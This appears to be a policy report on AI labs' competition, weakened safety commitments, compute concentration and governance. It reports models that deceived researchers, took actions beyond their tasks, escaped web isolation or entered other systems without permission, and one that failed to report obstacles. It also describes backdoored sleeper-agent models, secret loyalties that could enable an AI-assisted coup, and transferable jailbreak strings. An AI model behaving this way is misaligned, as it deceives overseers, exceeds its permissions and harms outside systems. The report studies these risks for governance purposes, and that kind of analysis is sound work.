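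Anthropic's main argument was about competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace, and the one that paused could lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

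It is uncertain whether the world would be less safe if one lab paused alone. In Gan's race model, one lab's restraint made a catastrophe less likely. But the model can't be used to test Anthropic's claim that a lab that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research, because every lab in the model devotes the same share of its compute to safety, whether it is ahead or behind.

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Two weeks before the change, the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research.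 Anthropic (2026) admitted on its page of policy updates that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like. Without an automatic pause, the company has less reason to understate what its models can do, but it is also freer to carry on after admitting that they are dangerous.

Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases outside experts must review the reports. METR's criticism of the February report shows that outsiders can find real weaknesses, but Anthropic does not have to stop after a bad review.

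Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it commits to delay only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it commits to delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither commitment applies when several labs are close together and one of them is careless, which is when the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best.

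Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion that same month, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, so a shortage of money does not explain the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

### Weaker safeguards if a rival's are weaker

Other companies had already made their precautions depend on those of their rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, examined the safety policies of 13 developers. At least six of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) stated or implied that they compare the risk from their models with the risk from models already available.

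OpenAI's April 2025 version has the most conditions. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Meta counts a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Under that test, two equally dangerous models could both avoid the critical rating, because the catastrophe could occur with either one.

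The reasoning behind these rules is sensible up to a point, because stricter safeguards on one model may achieve little if a terrorist can already get help from another. But Williams and colleagues note that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and would gain no advantage from using both together. Companies also struggle to measure their own models' abilities and safeguards, let alone a competitor's.

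The reasoning is weakest for loss of control, because each additional model is another chance for something to go wrong. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, and adding a second like it doubles the risk. If the chances are independent, six such models would raise the risk to nearly 6 percent, even though each company could say it had added only one percentage point.

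Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers. The regulator sets a minimum standard for all airlines, but under these AI policies the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone else.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The article cites reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks, who called this "moving the goalposts". Several of the reviewers have long warned about advanced AI, so they may judge companies harshly, but anyone can check the changes by comparing old and new versions of the policies.

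### Following their own rules

Companies have also interpreted their existing rules in their own favor. Gallagher describes cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI said the rule did not apply to coding models.

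In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's rules appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. The company said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts found no ambiguity in the rules.

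Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system that month and at first said its evaluations of an older model covered the new version. It later said further tests had shown that the system was safe to launch. None of these releases led to a known disaster, and the companies may have been right about the danger in each case. The cases show only that a company that writes its own rules can also decide how to interpret them when it has a product ready to sell.

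California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it, so the state could not enforce the detailed promises in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. By making published frameworks enforceable, the law may have given companies a reason to promise less.

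### The Pentagon's contract

At the end of February 2026, days after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic lost business by refusing to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans.

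This is one of the clearest cases of a lab accepting a loss for the sake of restraint, and it shows how little that restraint may achieve if a rival takes the work. Anthropic did benefit from its refusal, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. Customers could understand a public refusal to build surveillance tools much more easily than an extra month of testing.

The refusal was also narrower than Anthropic's earlier position. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Investors' demands can't fully explain this case, because much of the pressure came from a government.

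### Products that companies held back

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better at working without human help than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

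OpenAI had a finished or nearly finished model, several close competitors and investors to impress, yet it acted on the results of its own alignment tests even though no law required it to. This is strong evidence against the idea that labs release whatever they can sell.

But caution and profit only partly conflicted. Businesses don't want an agent that lies to them or opens applications without permission, so OpenAI could have lost customers by releasing the model. It also already had a leading model on sale, and it released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI said the replacement took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, though in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. A harder test of a company's caution would be a model that customers liked but that showed signs of a danger only researchers could see.

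Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The delay may protect the company from shareholders who want quick results, but OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report, published the day after OpenAI confirmed it was shelving the model, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

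Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was another case of restraint, although a shortage of chips may have contributed. In October the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It did this even though it had judged the damage to be minimal and the suspension made some of its research less realistic.

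### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what they agreed each developer of frontier models should have:

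- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems they found.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

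The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. They accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the companies already followed some of these practices. Existing controls had not always worked. In August OpenAI disclosed that a model had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, which led to a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission. Outside auditors could find such weaknesses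 before a model does. But the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop and, as Gan notes, no limit on speed.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on October 26 and began trading on November 19. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Its market value at the end of the first day was about $1.75 trillion.

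Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk. Careful lawyers would probably include the warning whether or not the managers thought a catastrophe was likely.

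In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's full prospectus for investors. He found that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, whose dangers Anthropic itself has warned about, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

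A pause would be expensive for Anthropic. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the leases alone equal more than six years of revenue at that rate. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic has plenty of cash for safety work, about $131 billion by Mowshowitz's count, but it can afford the payments it has promised only if sales keep growing.

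### What the trust and the foundation can block

Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh investors' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic also designed a trust, which lawyers described for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

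The trustees could act through those directors to replace the chief executive or stop a release, but they have little direct power over safety decisions. The board must consult the trust before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, but doesn't need its consent. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers need their approval.

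Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside shareholders therefore can't take over the board, even if they object to a delay. They can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and lower the value of its employees' stock.

A supermajority of Anthropic's investors could abolish the trust, according to a Harvard paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June. Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule it under the arrangements for the share sale. The trust therefore protects safety much better against outside investors than against founders and staff who want to go faster.

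Experts quoted in ABC News's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when pursuing that benefit becomes costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said an ordinary company's directors may feel obliged to accept a very high takeover bid even if they distrust the buyer, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic can take other people's interests into account.

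OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the directors of its business, which is also a public benefit corporation. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can order precautions or halt a release. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. On paper, this gives the foundation a more direct power to stop a dangerous product than Anthropic's trust has. But when the agreement began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, and one observer told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the terms before a share sale.

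Legal powers can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at stake, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The dispute wasn't only about safety, but it showed that a board can't easily use its powers if the staff and the main investor both oppose it.

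### People who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 both to protest AI companies' conduct and to warn about the technology. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes him accusing frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged Anthropic's current models to be low-risk.

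David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's safety culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. In November it added that stricter requirements were delaying its releases, which is consistent with what it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

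People who give up well-paid jobs to complain are probably sincere, and Robinson was in a good position to see how OpenAI handled safety. But the few who resign in public are not a random sample of the thousands who work at these companies, because employees who think the precautions are adequate have no reason to write an open letter about them.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people follow his advice, the labs will lose some of their prestige and skill, but also the employees most likely to object to a dangerous release. There is evidence for both leaving and staying. Leike led a safety team at OpenAI and still did not get the compute the company had promised, but safety staff there helped stop a model two years later.

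The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei had signed, organised a new statement on November 18 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic had given its general answer in February, arguing that if a careful lab stopped alone, careless ones would be left to develop the most advanced AI. That argument could justify almost any speed as long as another lab is less careful, so its strength depends on whether Anthropic uses its position to make the others slow down.

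### What the record can prove

The companies' behaviour broadly fits the race models. They made their firmest promises when dangerous capabilities seemed far off, and weakened them as keeping them required greater sacrifices. When Anthropic weakened its promises, it explicitly blamed competition. It had just raised a very large sum, so the studies of cash-poor airlines and factories can't explain its decision. Pressure to keep up with rivals is a much better explanation.

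But we can't observe how the same companies would have behaved with less investment, and other things changed at the same time. The American government turned against regulation and began to treat AI as a contest with China, which might have led a lab to weaken its promises even without pressure from investors. Companies also learned that some of their original thresholds were hard to measure, and rules that seemed sensible for chatbots in 2023 might not have suited the agents of 2026.

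Failures are also easier to see than restraint. A lab that spends two more months fixing a model before announcing it usually makes no news. Suppose labs faced 20 hard choices and were careful in half of them. If journalists learned of eight of the careless decisions but only two of the careful ones, the labs would seem careless 80 percent of the time.

Most of the evidence is about promises and procedures, so it is hard to say how much the danger itself has changed. Anthropic might take the same precautions under its new policy as it would have under the old one, but it no longer has a public commitment that rivals could have relied on when deciding whether to slow down themselves.

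### Do richer AI companies do more for safety?

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade AI companies on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). In summer 2026, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. The table compares their scores, some of them from eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

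| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | Fourth of nine |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F, last place |

The three leading labs have far more money than Mistral or DeepSeek and score much better. Among the rich companies, however, money doesn't predict the grade. Google and Meta have long had enormous profits, unlike Anthropic, yet both score lower. xAI received a failing grade despite having raised many billions of dollars. Fortune (2025) reported that every company received a D or an F for preventing an existential catastrophe in the winter 2025 edition, and this was still the weakest category in the summer of 2026.

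There is no clear pattern within companies either. Anthropic's valuation rose many times over between the two summers, but its score on the institute's index hardly moved. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, which rates how developers manage risk, lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. SaferAI lowered the rating in 2024 because Anthropic had replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones. The institute's index is broader and also covers research, governance and present harms.

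Grades like these partly measure how much a company publishes. The institute's reviewers relied mostly on public documents and a questionnaire. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire, and all three companies that failed were among these four. A rich lab can hire people to write policies and fill in questionnaires, which may raise its score without making its models much safer. Mistral also objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safeguards.

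Published safety research is similarly biased toward subjects that companies have commercial reasons to study. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published a great deal of safety work, much of which required expensive models. But when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed their papers in 2024, it found that they concentrated on subjects like learning from human feedback and understanding how models work inside. They wrote little about what happens when many AI systems interact, which companies have less commercial reason to study.

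Spending would be a better measure of priorities, but companies generally report research and development as a single sum. Even a willing lab would have trouble separating safety spending from capability spending, because the same training can make a model both more obedient and easier to sell. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers proposed in 2023 that companies devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Outsiders can't tell how close any frontier lab comes to that. OpenAI never published how much of its promised 20 percent the team received.

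## Is it safer or more dangerous for a few organisations to hold the money and the chips?

A company without close rivals could take its time over safety, but nobody else would be strong enough to stop it from misusing its AI. Which matters more depends partly on which organisations hold which resources, and chips are the easiest resource to count.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Nvidia chips make up most of the world's AI compute, and the same five companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its best AI chips between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

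Spending is similarly concentrated. In May, Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. This year's capital budgets at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to nearly three quarters of that, though some of that money is for things other than AI.

Frontier labs don't necessarily own the chips they use. The table combines estimates of the labs' compute at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with information about their suppliers from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

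| Lab | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI |

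Together, these five labs used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. Their share could grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic now used 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can last unless AI transforms the economy.

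The labs' suppliers are often their investors too. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion, and the labs had agreed to spend much of that money on their investors' computing services. The staff warned that such deals could make it hard for a lab to change supplier and could give cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor.

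In a similar deal in November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Cloud companies also sell the labs' models to their own customers and share the revenue, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

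These ties could slow a race or speed it up. An investor with stakes in two labs loses less when one beats the other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this would lower enmity and so reduce haste. But cloud companies and chip makers earn more when every lab buys more compute, so they have little reason to ask any lab to slow down.

### Few owners, but no clear leader

In most race models, having fewer competitors is safer, and a lab with a long lead could stop for months to test a model without losing its place. So far, concentration has not produced such a leader. OpenAI used an estimated 10 percent more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Because OpenAI's computing power was growing fourfold a year, a 10 percent lead equalled about 25 days of growth, and its lead over Anthropic equalled a little over three months.

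Compute is only a rough guide to whose models are best, but it suggests that several labs have models of similar quality. A handful of companies own most of the chips, but no lab is far enough ahead to pause without much risk of being overtaken. The public is therefore exposed to some of the dangers of concentration without its main safety benefit.

A long lead also helps only if the leader uses it for safety. Anthropic has promised to delay in some circumstances if it is clearly ahead, but a leader could instead use the time to get further ahead or sell products.

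### Chips as something governments can control

Concentration makes the industry easier to regulate. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that the best way to control AI is through compute. Chips can't be copied the way data and algorithms can. Inspectors can count them, sellers can refuse to supply them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Very few companies can make the best chips or the machines that print them, so a government needs only a few firms to cooperate to find out who has large amounts of compute or to cut someone off.

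The United States is now testing part of this idea. It already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips over the internet from data centres elsewhere. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting around the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

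Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives a technical threshold that works out to roughly 760 H100s. OpenAI uses more than 2,000 times as much compute. Operators have to add up the compute in linked data centres, and the rule still applies if a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

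The rule is a few weeks old, so nobody yet knows how well it works. Much depends on whether data centres can identify their real customers, since a company could rent chips through an intermediary. A threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, work that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years.

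American policy has also changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which the Trump administration declined to enforce and has now formally withdrawn. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule required exporters to have an independent laboratory test every shipment and to list remote users in China and several other countries. These checks were a condition for selling more chips, though similar inspections could one day help to enforce a limit on dangerous training.

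The November rule is meant to protect an American lead, and it places no limit on how fast American labs may develop AI. If it holds Chinese labs back, American labs will have more room to be careful, but nothing obliges them to be. The rule may even increase concentration, because it requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters.

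### How a few people could use AI to take power

In August 1991 elite Soviet soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. People who try to seize power have needed the help of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that someone with enough capable AI systems could seize power without that help.

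The simplest way would be to replace people with AI that obeys one leader. A president might introduce AI into the army and the civil service on grounds of cost, while making sure it obeyed the president's orders, even illegal ones. By the time the president gave an illegal order, few people would be in a position to refuse it.

A secret loyalty would be harder to notice. A lab's chief executive, or a few engineers, could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. The army might buy the model because it performed well. If the model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested a simpler kind of hidden behaviour. They trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

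Leaders of a lab could also keep a much stronger model to themselves. They could run huge numbers of copies to plan a takeover, break into government computers or design weapons. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, very fast progress could let the first project to build AGI determine what happens next. The project might give power back, for example by publishing the model, but that would be its own choice. The essay calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast, large and concentrated the advance is.

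Competition offers some protection, because a plotter at one of five similar labs would face four other labs with comparable AI. It protects people less from their own government, which needs only one willing supplier. After Anthropic refused some military uses of its models, the Pentagon quickly reached a deal with OpenAI.

No coup of this kind has happened, and one would require AI that can replace soldiers and officials rather than just advise them. If armies and ministries adopt AI slowly, courts and legislatures will have time to object. Davidson and colleagues recommend using that time to check models for secret loyalties, give several institutions access to the strongest systems, and train models to refuse to help with a coup. These measures are much easier to adopt while no one has a decisive lead.

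### Spending on the 2026 elections

Rich companies can also gain influence legally. Super PACs are American political groups that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), two rival networks of super PACs spent $79 million of AI money on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

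Public First, the other network, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total for the race is $21.3 million, slightly less than those two figures combined. In June, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. So even if Leading the Future's money defeated Bores, the winner was not an opponent of regulation. The spending may still have made other politicians warier of writing such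 laws.

After the primaries the groups grew cautious. By late October they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, and observers told Sledge that the companies had noticed how much voters disliked AI. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

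Win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI groups, backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. But its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by November 4 (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). These losses don't prove that the money was useless, because donors may spend most on candidates who are already in trouble.

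The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business usually gets its way on technical questions that voters ignore, and often loses once they start to care. Voters cared about AI in 2026, when they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Alarm about AI, whether justified or exaggerated, may therefore weaken the industry's lobbyists. They will probably have more success with dull but important questions, such as who chooses a lab's auditor. Money won't be the obstacle, since Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend more than $79 million an hour on capital projects.

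### Outside researchers

In 2004 about a fifth of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 nearly 70 percent did, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Researchers in industry can study the newest models but may need their employer's permission to publish their findings. University researchers have more freedom, but few universities can afford to train or even run models of that size.

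Outsiders also need the right kind of access. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's workings and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A lab that gives outsiders only a customer's account can therefore prevent them from finding the kind of secret loyalty that might make a coup possible.

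But a small group of evaluators can cover five labs more easily than fifty, and rich labs can pay for safety experiments that no university could afford. Concentration harms outside checking mainly when the labs can decide who evaluates them and what those evaluators see. A law that guaranteed access, or public money for compute, could reduce that problem without creating new competitors.

### One flaw in every copy

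In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. The flaw was simple, but it caused widespread damage because a large share of the world's airlines, banks and hospitals used the same product. If they all came to rely on the same AI model, a mistake in its training or a new method of attack could affect all of them at once.

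Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance of failing seriously in any year. If every hospital uses the same model, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them fail together. If the hospitals are divided equally among five models that fail independently, the chance that at least one model fails rises to 4.9 percent, but the chance that all five fail is only one in ten billion. The average number of hospitals affected is the same in both cases. But when only a fifth of hospitals fail, the country can move their patients to the others, which it can't do when all of them fail at once.

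Different companies' models don't fail independently. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made open models comply with harmful requests. The same strings also worked on about 88 percent of requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but on only 2 percent of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2. Having several suppliers therefore helps if their models differ, but it helps less if the models have learned from the same data or from each other.

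### Would merging the labs make AI safer?

The hospital example is the reverse of the argument about loss of control, in which each extra model is another chance for a system to escape. Extra models increase the danger if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but reduce it if a catastrophe requires all the models to fail at once.

| Danger | Likely effect of having fewer labs | Main reason |
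|---|---|---|
| A lab loses control of its AI | Lower | Less haste and fewer systems that could escape |
| Someone uses AI to seize power | Higher | Fewer people to win over and no equal rival |
| A shared flaw disables many services | Higher | More customers depend on each model |
| A thief or foreign state steals a model | Unclear | Fewer places to guard, but a more attractive target |

Some people want the United States and its allies to go further and combine their labs into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether this would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

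Merging the Western labs into one project would end the race between them but could intensify the one with China. According to *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, China might respond by trying to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best chips. Pausing might also be politically harder for a project created to beat China, even if it had a long lead. The project would probably have better security, but it might face larger and earlier attacks.

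A merger between AI labs could reduce one risk while increasing another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that several competing labs bring an 8 percent chance of losing control of AI and a 2 percent chance that somebody uses it to seize power. A merger that halved the first risk to 4 percent would lower the sum of the two as long as the second stayed below 6 percent. Adding the risks assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone concerned only with human extinction will find a merger more attractive than someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad.

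### When cooperation looks like collusion

Labs could get some of the benefits of a merger by agreeing to slow down together while staying separate. Such an agreement might be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

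In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains how antitrust law could hinder safety agreements between labs. Under one proposal, a lab whose model failed a safety test would notify the others, and all of them would stop developing similar models until they had adequate safeguards. This may be the most useful thing competitors could do about a dangerous capability. But a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the things the Sherman Act was written to prevent.

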